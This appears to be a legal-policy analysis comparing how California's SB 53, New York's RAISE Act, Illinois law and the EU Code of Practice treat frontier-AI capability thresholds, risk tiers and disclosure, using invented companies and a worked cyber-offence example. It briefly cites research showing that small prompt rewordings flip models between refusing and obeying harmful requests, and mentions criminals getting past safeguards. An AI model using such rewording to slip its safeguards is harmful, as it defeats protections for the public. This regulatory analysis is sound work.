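The section almost certainly does not require a company to explain why it first set a threshold where it did. The legislature required companies to publish a justification when they materially change their frameworks, including when they move a threshold, and to justify any redactions, but it put no such requirement in the threshold clause.

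A single, broadly worded threshold could cover every kind of harm in the definition of catastrophic risk. A company with a threshold only for biological weapons would have a weaker case that it complies, because it would not have stated how it identifies other kinds of dangerous capabilities.

The most important uncertainty is whether SB 53 requires a company to publish its thresholds. Several parts of the statute suggest that it does. It defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols", and employees can't follow a protocol that leaves out the event that triggers it. The company must also comply with its framework, which means little if nobody can tell when the framework applies. Section 5(b) instructs courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes, and the legislature's stated aims include "standardized, and objective reporting". *California’s Newsom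 to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again*, from the legislative tracker MultiState, assumes that thresholds must be published, summarising the bill as if the framework itself had to define the threshold.

The bill's history supports the weaker reading. In July 2025 the draft required companies to describe their testing procedures and mitigations "in specific detail", and to say how far outsiders could reproduce their risk assessments. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) sets out amendments proposed that month that would have gone further. They would have required companies to include capability thresholds in both their safety protocols and the reports they publish with each model, and to disclose when a model exceeded a threshold. The enacted law contains none of this wording. By September the committee was listing simpler disclosure requirements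 among the concessions to the bill's opponents. It described the remaining duty as explaining "whether and how" a company assesses and manages catastrophic risk.

A court could reasonably conclude that the legislature meant to let companies be brief, but concluding that they can keep their thresholds secret would be a bigger step. The July draft required a company to write, implement and publish its protocol, and the final law added a duty to comply with it. That duty makes the most sense if the protocol contains terms definite enough to violate.

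### Two invented threshold statements

Suppose Company A publishes this:

> A model reaches our biological threshold if at least 4 of 40 volunteers with a biology degree but no laboratory experience can use it, with its safeguards off, to complete a harmless stand-in for making a pathogen. We run this trial before every release.

Company B publishes this:

> We monitor our models closely for emerging capabilities that could contribute to severe harm. When our experts judge that a model's risk profile has changed significantly, we adopt proportionate safeguards.

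Company A's statement satisfies the clause for biological weapons on any reading, because it identifies a capability, a test and a result that counts as crossing the threshold. The company would still need to address cyberattacks and loss of control elsewhere in its framework. It hasn't explained why it chose four volunteers, how many would succeed without the model, or how many people might die if the model were misused, but California doesn't require it to. If the company raised the threshold from four volunteers to 36, the statement would protect the public much less but would still be as precise and lawful as before.

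Company B's statement probably fails because it doesn't identify any capability, or explain what makes a change "significant" and how the experts would tell. Two experts could reach opposite conclusions about the same model while both following the framework. Company B's lawyers could still argue that the statement describes an approach, which is monitoring followed by expert judgement.

Company B could probably comply with California's law by adding one sentence. The sentence could say that the company treats a model as high-risk if its experts conclude, after testing, that the model could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, could carry out a major cyberattack unsupervised, or could evade human control. This would describe a threshold and cover all the listed kinds of harm. An outsider still couldn't check whether the experts had applied the threshold properly, because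 "substantially" is too vague.

Company A has also taken on more legal risk by being precise. If five volunteers succeed and the company releases the model without the promised safeguards, the attorney general can prove the breach from the trial's records. To prove a breach by Company B, the attorney general would have to show that its experts didn't hold the view they recorded. SB 53 makes a company's framework binding but lets the company decide how specific to be, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to recommend Company B's approach.

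### New York and Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly repeated California's threshold clause, including the verb "approaches". New York's amended RAISE Act keeps the clause but changes the sentence that introduces it, requiring a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each item.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the framework describes | How the developer "approaches" thresholds | "In detail", how the developer "handles" thresholds | How the developer "approaches" thresholds |
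| Power to add to the duty by rule | None over framework content | An office in the Department of Financial Services | None stated in the act |

The difference between "handles" and "approaches" probably matters little. California also requires companies to implement their frameworks and comply with them, so they can't satisfy its law by describing a general attitude, even though "approaches" could refer to one and "handles" suggests what a company actually does.

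"In detail" is more likely to change the duty. Even with the extra sentence, Company B's statement would be hard to defend as a detailed description. New York still wouldn't require the company to adopt a numerical threshold, because expert judgement can be described in detail too. The company could explain who the experts are, what evidence they see, what questions they have to answer and what happens when they disagree. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, keeps "handles" but omits "in detail", so a company relying on it would miss the phrase most likely to affect what it has to write.

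New York's rulemaking power could matter more than either phrase. The new office can adopt rules to implement the act and consider additional publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could probably require every framework to list each threshold, the tests behind it and the evidence that would show it had been crossed. It probably couldn't choose the thresholds itself, because this part of its power concerns reporting and publication, and the act refers to thresholds "used by" the developer.

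California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power. SB 53 authorises it to adopt regulations only on recognising equivalent federal rules for incident reporting. In Illinois, starting in 2028, independent auditors will have to report whether a company has "substantially complied" with the section that contains the threshold clause. They will have to decide whether statements like Company B's are good enough, and companies may come to treat those decisions as the working interpretation of the law.

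Companies have little reason to write a separate framework for each state. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three laws as sharing a core template, and one sufficiently detailed document would satisfy all of them. From January 2027, New York's wording is therefore likely to determine how much companies say about thresholds in California and Illinois too.

### Whether standards supply the missing thresholds

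All three laws also require a company to describe how it incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. If a standards body agreed on a threshold for biological risk, companies would have to say how they had dealt with it, even if legislators didn't amend the laws. But the laws only require a description, so a company could probably explain that it had considered the threshold and chosen another.

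No recognised standard appears to supply such a threshold yet. The closest thing to an industry consensus is having capability thresholds at all. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found them in the policies of nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. But METR also found that xAI and Magic relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks while most of the others did not, so there is no industry-wide number for biological risk that a company could adopt. Nvidia and Cohere, it found, emphasised risks in particular fields of use instead of focusing only on catastrophe.

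Companies' proposals for future rules have the same gap. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* reviewed a federal framework that OpenAI had proposed to policymakers. It found that OpenAI had developed the structural parts, especially the override of state laws, in much more detail than how to measure risk, how to define thresholds or who would do the assessments. It concluded that policymakers would have to do most of the work on those three questions.

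### Who should set the thresholds

Critics object that the state laws let developers set their own thresholds. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), credits the law with holding companies to their own commitments but complains that it provides no systematic way to verify compliance. The group quotes Governor Newsom, who signed the bill, as saying that it "does a little, not enough". Self-set thresholds make compliance even harder to verify, because even a perfect audit of Company B could confirm only that its experts had exercised their judgement.

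Ben Lorica, a technology commentator who is cautious about new rules and considers the odds of an AI catastrophe fairly low, shares this concern. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) finds it practical in principle to make laboratories evaluate their internal models before using them to build successors, but asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model was safe enough. SB 53 leaves both decisions to the company, which loses money if it decides that a model isn't safe enough.

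The main defence of mandating disclosure is that legislators don't yet know what rules to write. John Bailey argues in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. In a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait. They present SB 53 as a way out. Companies have much of the expertise, so they design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, which the government uses to make better rules later.

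Company A's trial shows how immature the measurements are. Suppose a model enables exactly 10% of novices to complete the task, the rate set by the company's threshold of 4 in 40. In about 42% of trials, three or fewer volunteers would succeed by chance, and the company would conclude that the model was below the threshold. A model that enabled 15% to succeed would still fall below the threshold in about 13% of trials. A larger trial would reduce these errors, but it would still measure performance on a harmless substitute, and someone would have to judge how well that predicts success with a real pathogen. If a legislature wrote 10% into law, a trial of this size couldn't reliably show whether a model had reached it.

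A fixed number can also go out of date. On its page for *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, the Institute for Law & AI describes a "governance misspecification problem", in which careless drafting or new technology stops a legal proxy from serving its purpose. The state laws' compute threshold is already an example, since several leading models seem to have fallen below it within a year. A threshold based on a test score could have become just as outdated. For example, OpenAI's o3 would have met a threshold set in 2025 at outperforming most expert virologists before the company thought its models gave novices meaningful help.

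These are good reasons not to put a number in a statute, but they aren't reasons against requiring a company to publish its own number, the test behind it and its reasons for choosing it. A legislature doesn't need to know the right threshold to require those disclosures, and companies could revise them as measurement improved. California's July draft moved in this direction by requiring specific detail and an account of reproducibility. If SB 53 is meant to generate evidence for later rules, as the Carnegie report holds, a statement like Company B's provides almost none.

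More detail also has drawbacks. A company that materially modifies its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. If the framework specifies every test, routine improvements could trigger that duty, and the company might move the specifics into internal documents that outsiders can't read. Ziosi and colleagues count the level of detail among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. A sensible division would put the threshold, the type of evidence and the reasoning in the framework, and the test protocols in the reports on individual models.

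Independent assurance is a middle course between thresholds that companies choose and thresholds that the state imposes. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the government must provide this assurance at first, because no private market for it exists yet, and should approve any private assurers that take over later. Such an assurer could reject a vague or implausibly high threshold without having to name the correct one. But its staff would need to understand the tests as well as the companies do, and the Carnegie report's premise is that much of that expertise is inside the companies.

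The argument that fixed thresholds are premature also depends on someone periodically checking whether it still holds. California has had the duty longest, but SB 53 doesn't assign anyone to check whether measurement has become good enough for the state to require more. The state's yearly review covers who and what the law applies to, but not what a framework must contain. New York's office can recommend changes to any part of its act in annual reports from January 2028, and the Illinois agency can do the same from January 2029.

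## What the EU asks developers to set and justify

A developer that signs the EU's Code of Practice has to set measurable tiers of risk, explain how it uses them to decide whether a model is acceptable, and justify that method to the regulator. None of the three US states requires as much. But the developer still chooses how much risk to accept, and it can decline to sign the Code, because the binding law behind it does not mention thresholds.

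### The binding duty and the voluntary Code

The AI Act calls a developer that puts a model on the EU market a "provider", and Article 55 applies to every provider of a model with systemic risk (consolidated text of 27 July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*). Providers must evaluate their models using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, but this duty sets no level to which they must reduce a risk. The European Commission began enforcing these duties on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

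The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, turns the duty into ten commitments, the fourth of which deals with acceptable risk. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) both describe adherence as giving a "presumption of conformity" with the Act, but the Code's objectives state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission has promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code.

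The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, but this chapter covers thresholds, so xAI has made the same commitments on them as the companies that signed the whole Code. Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign, according to Khayat of the law firm UGGC Avocats. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba is on the list.

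Many of the 21 companies on the list don't have to set tiers, because they don't make models powerful enough for the chapter to apply. The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

A company that does not adhere to the Code must show by "other adequate means" that it complies with the Act. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it must report its measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and explain how they satisfy the law. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with the Code's. It also warns that these companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information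 on 24 August 2026, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026).

Meta could therefore comply with Article 55 without setting any tiers. But a gap analysis would show that the tiers were missing, and Meta would have to explain in some other way how it knows when it has reduced a risk enough. Signatories can also withdraw from the Code at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, and if it updates the Code, each company decides whether to sign the new version.

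### How Measure 4.1 works

After identifying the systemic risks its model may pose, a developer defines tiers for each one under Measure 4.1. Tiers are levels of capability that correspond to levels of risk. A tier's definition must include capability, and can also include other elements, such as an estimate of harm or the model's propensities (what it tends to do, rather than what it can do). If tiers don't suit a particular risk, the developer can use another kind of criterion, except for the four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

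The four specified risks came out of a dispute among the Code's negotiators. Some thought systemic risk should mean mainly extreme dangers, and others wanted equal concern for fundamental rights. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes the result as a compromise in which fundamental rights are among the five broad types of risk that developers must consider, but the four specified risks are mostly traditional safety concerns. A developer that identifies large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk may therefore judge it without tiers. There is a practical case for this, since Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues consider capability-based criteria poorly suited to harms that a model's performance alone doesn't reveal (*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026).

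Under the Code, the tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. A developer must therefore define a new tier as soon as a model passes the highest one. Otherwise, it could keep releasing stronger models without ever reaching another tier.

Reaching a tier doesn't automatically make a model unacceptable. Under a draft from early 2025, developers would have separated acceptable tiers from unacceptable ones, according to a summary on the legal research service Lexis+. Under the final text, each developer describes how it uses its tiers to decide whether each risk, and the model's overall risk, is acceptable. One company might treat a tier as a ban on release, while another might add safeguards at that point. Each must also justify how its method "ensures" that the risks are acceptable, which is demanding because a company can follow its method and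 still fail to ensure that result.

The developer then applies its criteria with a safety margin, which has to allow for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that the tests understated what it can do, or that people find ways around the safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often left such a margin out of their frameworks, so following this part of the Code would require a change in practice.

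Measure 1.1 requires the developer to set out its tiers in its safety framework, with its reasons for them and a general description of the safeguards it would need at each tier. The framework must also estimate when the developer will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer must explain its assumptions. None of the state laws requires such a forecast. The forecast gives the regulator advance notice of more capable models, and comparing it with the actual date shows how well the developer judged its own progress.

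CSET considers it critical that developers define the tiers in advance, so they can't loosen their standards just before a release. This argument is strongest for a developer's first covered model. The developer has to approve its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before release, often while it is still testing the model. For later models, the developer can revise its existing framework as long as it records what it changed and why. Preventing looser standards then depends on how critically the AI Office reads those reasons.

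### A worked example: offensive cyber capability

The developer, tiers and figures in this example are invented. The developer is preparing to release a model that is unusually good at programming.

Cyber offence is one of the four compulsory risks, so the developer has to create scenarios for it. It picks one that Ziosi and colleagues use as an illustration, in which a moderately resourced criminal group uses AI to collect email addresses, write convincing phishing messages and generate malicious software, and then extorts money from small and medium-sized firms.

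Next, the developer estimates how probable and how severe the harm is:

without the model: 2,000 attacks × 10% success × €200,000 = €40 million a year

with the model, before safeguards: 3,000 attacks × 20% success × €200,000 = €120 million a year

The model would add €80 million of expected damage a year. The developer has also defined three tiers:

- Tier 1: the model exploits known software flaws in at least half of a set of test tasks.
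- Tier 2: it takes over a simulated company network, without human help, in at least half of its attempts.
- Tier 3: it does the same while human defenders try to stop it.

The model is well past Tier 1. It takes over the undefended network in 8 of 20 attempts, or 40%, which would put it below Tier 2. But 20 attempts are too few to be sure, and the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 19% to 64%. The developer's earlier models also improved by about ten percentage points after release, as customers built better tools around them. For these reasons, the developer had decided beforehand to treat any score of 30% or more as reaching Tier 2. It now applies the Tier 2 safeguards, which are filters on cyber requests and monitoring of suspicious accounts.

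In testing, these safeguards prevent 75% of the added damage, which leaves €20 million a year, below the developer's ceiling of €30 million. The safety margin also has to cover criminals' attempts to get past the filters, so the developer assumes that the safeguards will prevent only 60% of the damage in real use. That leaves €32 million, which is over the ceiling.

Under Measure 4.2, the developer can't go ahead while it judges a risk unacceptable. It limits the model's strongest cyber functions to customers it has vetted and repeats the assessment. Even on cautious assumptions, the safeguards now prevent 70% of the added damage, leaving €24 million of it. The developer releases the model and explains its reasoning in a report to the AI Office. The model never beat the defended network, so it has not reached Tier 3, but the developer forecasts that a successor will in 6 to 12 months.

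The safety margin changed the outcome twice, but the outcome also depended on the ceiling, which the developer chose itself. If the developer had chosen €100 million, the model would have been under the ceiling even without safeguards.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. This developer compared the model with a world that didn't have it. If it had assumed that criminals could use a rival's equally capable model, its estimate of the added damage would have been close to zero. Measure 3.4, which covers risk estimates, doesn't specify a baseline. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers use several, including their own previous models and those of competitors. They warn of a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which each release adds little risk compared with the one before while the total risk keeps rising.

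### What the Code leaves to the developer

The invented developer could also have estimated the risk in words instead of calculating it. Measure 3.4 allows this, and one of its own examples is "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high". Tiers have to be measurable, but the risk they stand for does not. A company could therefore establish very precisely that its model has reached Tier 2, and then accept the risk at that tier based only on a verbal estimate.

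The Code's glossary doesn't define "measurable" either. A success rate on a fixed test clearly qualifies, but it's less clear whether a grade from a panel of experts would. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a developer's cyber threshold, which a model reaches if it gives attackers "sufficient uplift" in high-impact attacks to add expected harm at a "severe scale". Nobody could measure this without first deciding what "sufficient" and "severe" mean, so on a strict reading of the Code the threshold wouldn't be measurable. The paper gave that developer's framework 4% for setting a risk tolerance.

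Even a precise score may be a poor guide to danger. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) points out that the law gives developers a loose set of risks to assess but doesn't specify which tests produce meaningful evidence about them. Its tool runs existing safety benchmarks in their original form, in reworded versions with the same intent, and in more realistic tasks where the model acts as an agent. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, cite research in which small changes to a prompt made leading models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests at rates of 5% to 20%. A developer that tests its safeguards with only one phrasing could therefore seriously overestimate them.

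Measure 4.1 applies the word "appropriate" to the tiers, any alternative criteria and the safety margin. The glossary defines it as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. It defines best practice as what providers of these models accept as best. The standard is therefore partly circular, since an industry with lax practices could cite them as evidence of what is appropriate.

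Still, the word "appropriate" gives the AI Office more grounds to challenge a company's thresholds than California's attorney general has. The principles in the Code's recitals state that appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art, and that signatories should interpret every measure in light of the goal of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. If a company's first cyber tier began with models that could shut down a continent's power grid unaided, the AI Office could argue that the tier was unsuitable for that goal. California's law probably gives no basis for the same objection.

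The Code also gives developers no method for combining individual risks into a judgment of a model's overall risk. If a model is just inside the developer's limits for cyberattacks, weapons and manipulation, the developer must still decide whether the three risks together are acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies' frameworks mostly omitted this step or left it implicit. They add that it isn't settled whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. Under the better reading of the Code, it does, because Measure 4.1 requires each risk and the overall risk to be acceptable.

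Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the problem comes from the AI Act itself, which turns systemic risk into a flexible and uncertain legal category. In November 2026, an open letter from three civil society groups and their supporters asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what developers report about their tests and computing power (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Inspectors could then catch false test results, but this would not fix the problem, because they cannot verify a ceiling of €100 million, which is a choice about how much damage to accept.

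### Why the drafters set no figure

The recitals give some reasons for flexibility. They describe finding the best ways to make models safe as "an evolving challenge", and state that scrutiny should be in proportion to the risk and that more efficient ways of achieving equal or better safety are welcome. These are sensible reasons to let developers choose their methods, but weaker reasons to let them choose the level of risk, since a company that had to stay under a public limit could still use any method that worked.

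The law may have left the drafters little choice. In their joint statement, the chairs and vice-chairs refer to "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". One constraint seems clear, though they don't spell it out. The Code exists to show how developers can meet the duties in Article 55, and because that article sets no level of acceptable risk, independent experts had little authority to set one. The chairs and vice-chairs also asked for regular updates and continuing guidance from the AI Office, so they didn't regard the text as finished.

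*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, which Marta Ziosi, one of the vice-chairs, co-wrote, has since set out the scientific difficulties. Numerical scores are easy to compare, but they can hide uncertainty and suggest more precision than the evidence supports. Loss of control has no relevant historical record, and harms such as discrimination are hard to estimate even roughly. A single risk may also involve many interacting scenarios, which one figure would summarise badly.

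This is a strong argument against requiring the same kind of number for every risk. It is less convincing for cybercrime, which has far more data, yet the Code gives developers the same freedom there as for loss of control.

### Proposals for a public or numerical limit

Ziosi and colleagues point out that in aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration, not each manufacturer, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. They suggest that more consistent thresholds across AI companies would help outsiders understand the risks and developers' choices. Some of the research they review proposes asking the public or panels of stakeholders to help decide how much risk is acceptable.

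Levy and Perl want to apply the aviation model to AI in two stages. First, a public authority sets an acceptable probability of failure and the range of conditions in which the system must work. Second, statistical software tests the system without looking inside it and calculates an upper bound on how often it fails. The system passes if that bound is below the authority's limit. This design is attractive because it separates a value judgement, which belongs to the public, from an engineering measurement.

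The method is better suited to the automatic braking system on which Levy and Perl demonstrate it than to a model that criminals want to misuse. It treats failures as random, and Levy and Perl state that it doesn't measure malicious attacks. But an attacker keeps trying until something works. A safeguard that failed independently on one request in 10,000 might look excellent in a certificate, yet someone who sent 50,000 automated requests would have a better than 99% chance of getting through at least once.

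A more modest reform would require developers to state the risk limits they already apply. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends that companies specify the maximum risk they will accept, ideally as a probability and a severity, and keep it separate from their capability thresholds. According to the assessment, a company that releases models already accepts some level of risk, whether or not it has written that level down.

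Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, proposes a public taxonomy of the decisions behind safety claims, such as what a company means by "safe" and when it stops testing. The taxonomy would let outsiders see what companies had decided without requiring any particular decision. Martino Lena argues that developers don't currently have to disclose these choices as choices. That understates what signatories must already give the AI Office, since they have to justify their acceptance criteria and keep a record of key decisions. The complaint that the regulator can't easily compare companies' definitions is much harder to answer.

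The AI Office could address that complaint without rewriting the Code, because it can issue guidance on the Code's concepts. It could ask all signatories to estimate the damage from the same few cyber scenarios, use the same baseline, and state the ceiling they applied. The answers would show whether one developer accepts ten times as much expected damage as another. This would not create a public limit, but a public authority would need that information before it could set a sensible one.

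### The Code and the state laws compared

| | EU Code of Practice | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer provides | Risk tiers based on capabilities, and how it uses them | A description of how it defines and assesses the thresholds it uses |
| Must thresholds be measurable? | Yes | No |
| Must one lie beyond the current model? | Yes | No |
| Must the developer justify its original choice? | Yes | Almost certainly not |
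| Must it include a safety margin? | Yes | No |
| Must it forecast when it will pass the next tier? | Yes | No |
| Legal force | Voluntary, and signatories can withdraw | Binding on large frontier developers |

The Code also asks for less publicity, since signatories publish only summaries, and only where that is necessary to deal with systemic risk.

The largest difference between the two systems is that the Code requires signatories to justify their thresholds. Company A, the invented firm, tests whether its model can help 40 novices complete a harmless task that stands in for making a pathogen. In California, it could set its threshold at 36 successes from the start and never explain why. If it signed the Code, it would have to explain to the AI Office why a model that helped 35 of the 40 could still pose an acceptable risk.

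## What the public sees and what only regulators see

A large developer in California has to publish its safety framework, but no state office automatically receives the parts the developer blacks out. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the regulator gets the complete framework and the public may get only a summary, or nothing. Neither system requires a company to publish the test data behind a claim that its model is below a threshold.

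Company A, the invented firm from the earlier examples, has a biological threshold of 4 successes among 40 novice volunteers. Suppose it is about to release a model with which 3 of the 40 succeeded, and its staff already use a stronger, unreleased model to write code for the next model.

### The published framework in California

Company A must put its framework on its website "clearly and conspicuously". It can redact passages only when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. Under the California Legislature's text, it must also describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

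Because redactions must be "necessary", the threshold itself should stay visible. Company A could reasonably remove the protocol for its stand-in task, because the details might show an attacker which steps of making a pathogen are hard. It would struggle to justify removing the number four, which is no use to an attacker and little use to a competitor.

Under SB 53, nobody approves redactions in advance. The law has no procedure for giving the unredacted framework to the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services, so an official who suspected a company of hiding too much would have to obtain the text through an investigation or a lawsuit.

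Three business groups, CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, objected to requiring companies to justify redactions. In a letter reproduced in the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), they argued that the law should instead exempt trade secrets and security information from disclosure. Companies could then have left this information out without telling readers.

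### The transparency report for a new model

Company A must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases the model. The report must summarise the company's catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its framework. The company can include all this in a system card, a longer document about a model's training, test results and limitations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes publishing pre-release test results in system cards as common practice, so the duty adds little for developers that already do this.

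Because SB 53 requires only summaries, Company A could probably comply by writing that a trial with novices found the model below the company's biological threshold. Readers wouldn't learn that one more successful volunteer would have put the model at the threshold. They also couldn't work out that 3 successes among 40 volunteers are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 2% to 20%, a range that includes the 10% threshold. The law doesn't require the company to publish scores, test questions, transcripts or the outside evaluators' own reports.

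The statute's duty to summarise results probably requires a company to disclose that a model has crossed a threshold, though no provision expressly requires it. The California Legislature's floor analysis from September 2025 describes the report as covering "whether any denoted risk thresholds were attained". A summary that left out a crossed threshold could also break the law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

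### Models that stay inside the company

Company A doesn't have to publish a transparency report on its stronger model yet, because that duty applies when a company deploys a model, which SB 53 defines as making it available to a third party. The public can still read how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, because its framework must describe this.

The company's findings from applying that method go only to the state. The company must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and reports to the office in writing. Companies can file through a secure portal, according to the office's page about the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the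 summaries are exempt from public records requests.

An earlier version of the bill would have required more public disclosure. Late amendments, listed in the September floor analysis, removed internal-use assessments from the public disclosure requirements and required the confidential summaries instead. In the final act, the legislature justified this secrecy by saying that publishing the assessments could endanger people or make an incident harder to deal with. That is a good reason to withhold a description of a flaw in a company's monitoring, but a weaker reason to withhold the fact that an internal model has crossed a threshold.

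SB 53 allows more disclosure of safety incidents than of internal-use summaries. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public can't obtain incident reports through records requests either, but the office can send them to the legislature, the governor and the federal government. Starting in 2027, the office must also produce an anonymised annual report on incidents. SB 53 doesn't provide for similar sharing or reporting of internal-use summaries, so legislators deciding whether to tighten the law might never see even an overview of them.

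### What the EU's AI Office receives

If Company A signs the Code, Measure 1.4 requires it to give the AI Office access to its unredacted framework within five business days of completing internal approvals of the framework. It must also provide a Model Report by the time it puts the model on the EU market. It can redact the report only where national security laws require it to.

The Model Report contains much of the evidence that a California transparency report can omit. As Samwald and colleagues set out in the Code, it includes:

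- all test results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, with an account of how the company ran and scored each test;
- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks;
- a detailed justification for accepting the risks, including the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions in which the justification would fail;
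- any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality obligations allow.

The AI Office would therefore see the 3 successes in 40 and could question whether the company had left enough margin. Customers might already have the model by then, because the Code doesn't require the AI Office's approval before release. A company can even deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith and the company promptly supplies an interim report with its reasons for going ahead.

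California may learn about Company A's internal model sooner than the EU does. Signatories write a Model Report when they are about to put a model on the market. The report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and outline the company's development plans for the next six months. If Company A kept its stronger model in-house for a year, California should receive several summaries of any risk assessments the company made, while the AI Office might see only what the company included in its reports on other models.

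The public sees much less. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk. They can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They don't have to summarise the framework if all their models count as "similarly safe or safer", a category for models that compare well with a "safe reference model". They also don't have to summarise the Model Report for any model in that category. A company has to justify the classification in the Model Report, which the public doesn't see.

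AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* presents the published summaries as a firm requirement, omitting the condition that publication be necessary. The Code doesn't specify who decides what is necessary, so in practice the company will decide first. An outside researcher could argue that publication is always necessary for a leading model, because independent experts can't find mistakes in an assessment they haven't read about. The company could reply that the AI Office already has everything it needs to assess the risk. In March 2025, Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) criticised the Code's third draft for "diminishing transparency requirements overall".

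The AI Office can't simply publish what a company holds back, because the AI Act's confidentiality rules cover the information it receives under the Code. California's law may do more than the Code to inform Europeans about thresholds, since anyone can read a framework on a company's website, but this depends on the company using one framework for both systems. METR (2026) describes the state and EU frameworks as separate requirements, and neither system requires a company to combine them. Company A could put its measurable tiers in a document for the AI Office and publish a vaguer one for California.

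### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois copy California's rules on publication and redaction, and also require summaries about internal use. They differ mainly in what officials can ask for and share.

In New York, a developer needs the agreement of the new office in the Department of Financial Services to depart from the three-month schedule. The office can pass internal-use summaries to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the attorney general. It may also consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks, though the New York State Senate's text doesn't specify whether it could demand unredacted copies. According to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*, the version of the act that New York has since replaced explicitly gave the attorney general and the state's homeland security division access to a company's unredacted safety protocol on request.

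New York's confidentiality clause also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts reports on internal use "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one" from public records requests, but the duty to submit them is in section 1422. California put this duty in the same section as the publication rules, and New York's drafters seem to have moved it without correcting the reference. A journalist could argue that the exemption doesn't cover these reports, but a court would probably still protect them because the act requires the office to let companies submit them confidentially.

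Illinois requires the summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable, "to facilitate verification of model claims". This will make it easier to compare many reports, but it won't help anyone verify a claim if the evidence is missing. From 2028, Illinois will also give independent auditors access to the unredacted versions of published documents, while the state will get only a redacted copy of the audit report (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A private auditor working for the developer could therefore see more of its framework than the Illinois attorney general normally would.

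Both states will publish lists of the large frontier developers that have filed required statements about their identity and ownership. California has no such list, so if a company there hasn't published a framework, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the company is breaking the law or isn't covered by it.

| | Threshold | Test results | Internal-use assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Public, with redactions | Public summary | Confidential summary to the Office of Emergency Services |
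| New York, from 2027 | Public, with redactions; the state may require a copy by rule | Public summary | Confidential summary to the new office, which can share it within government |
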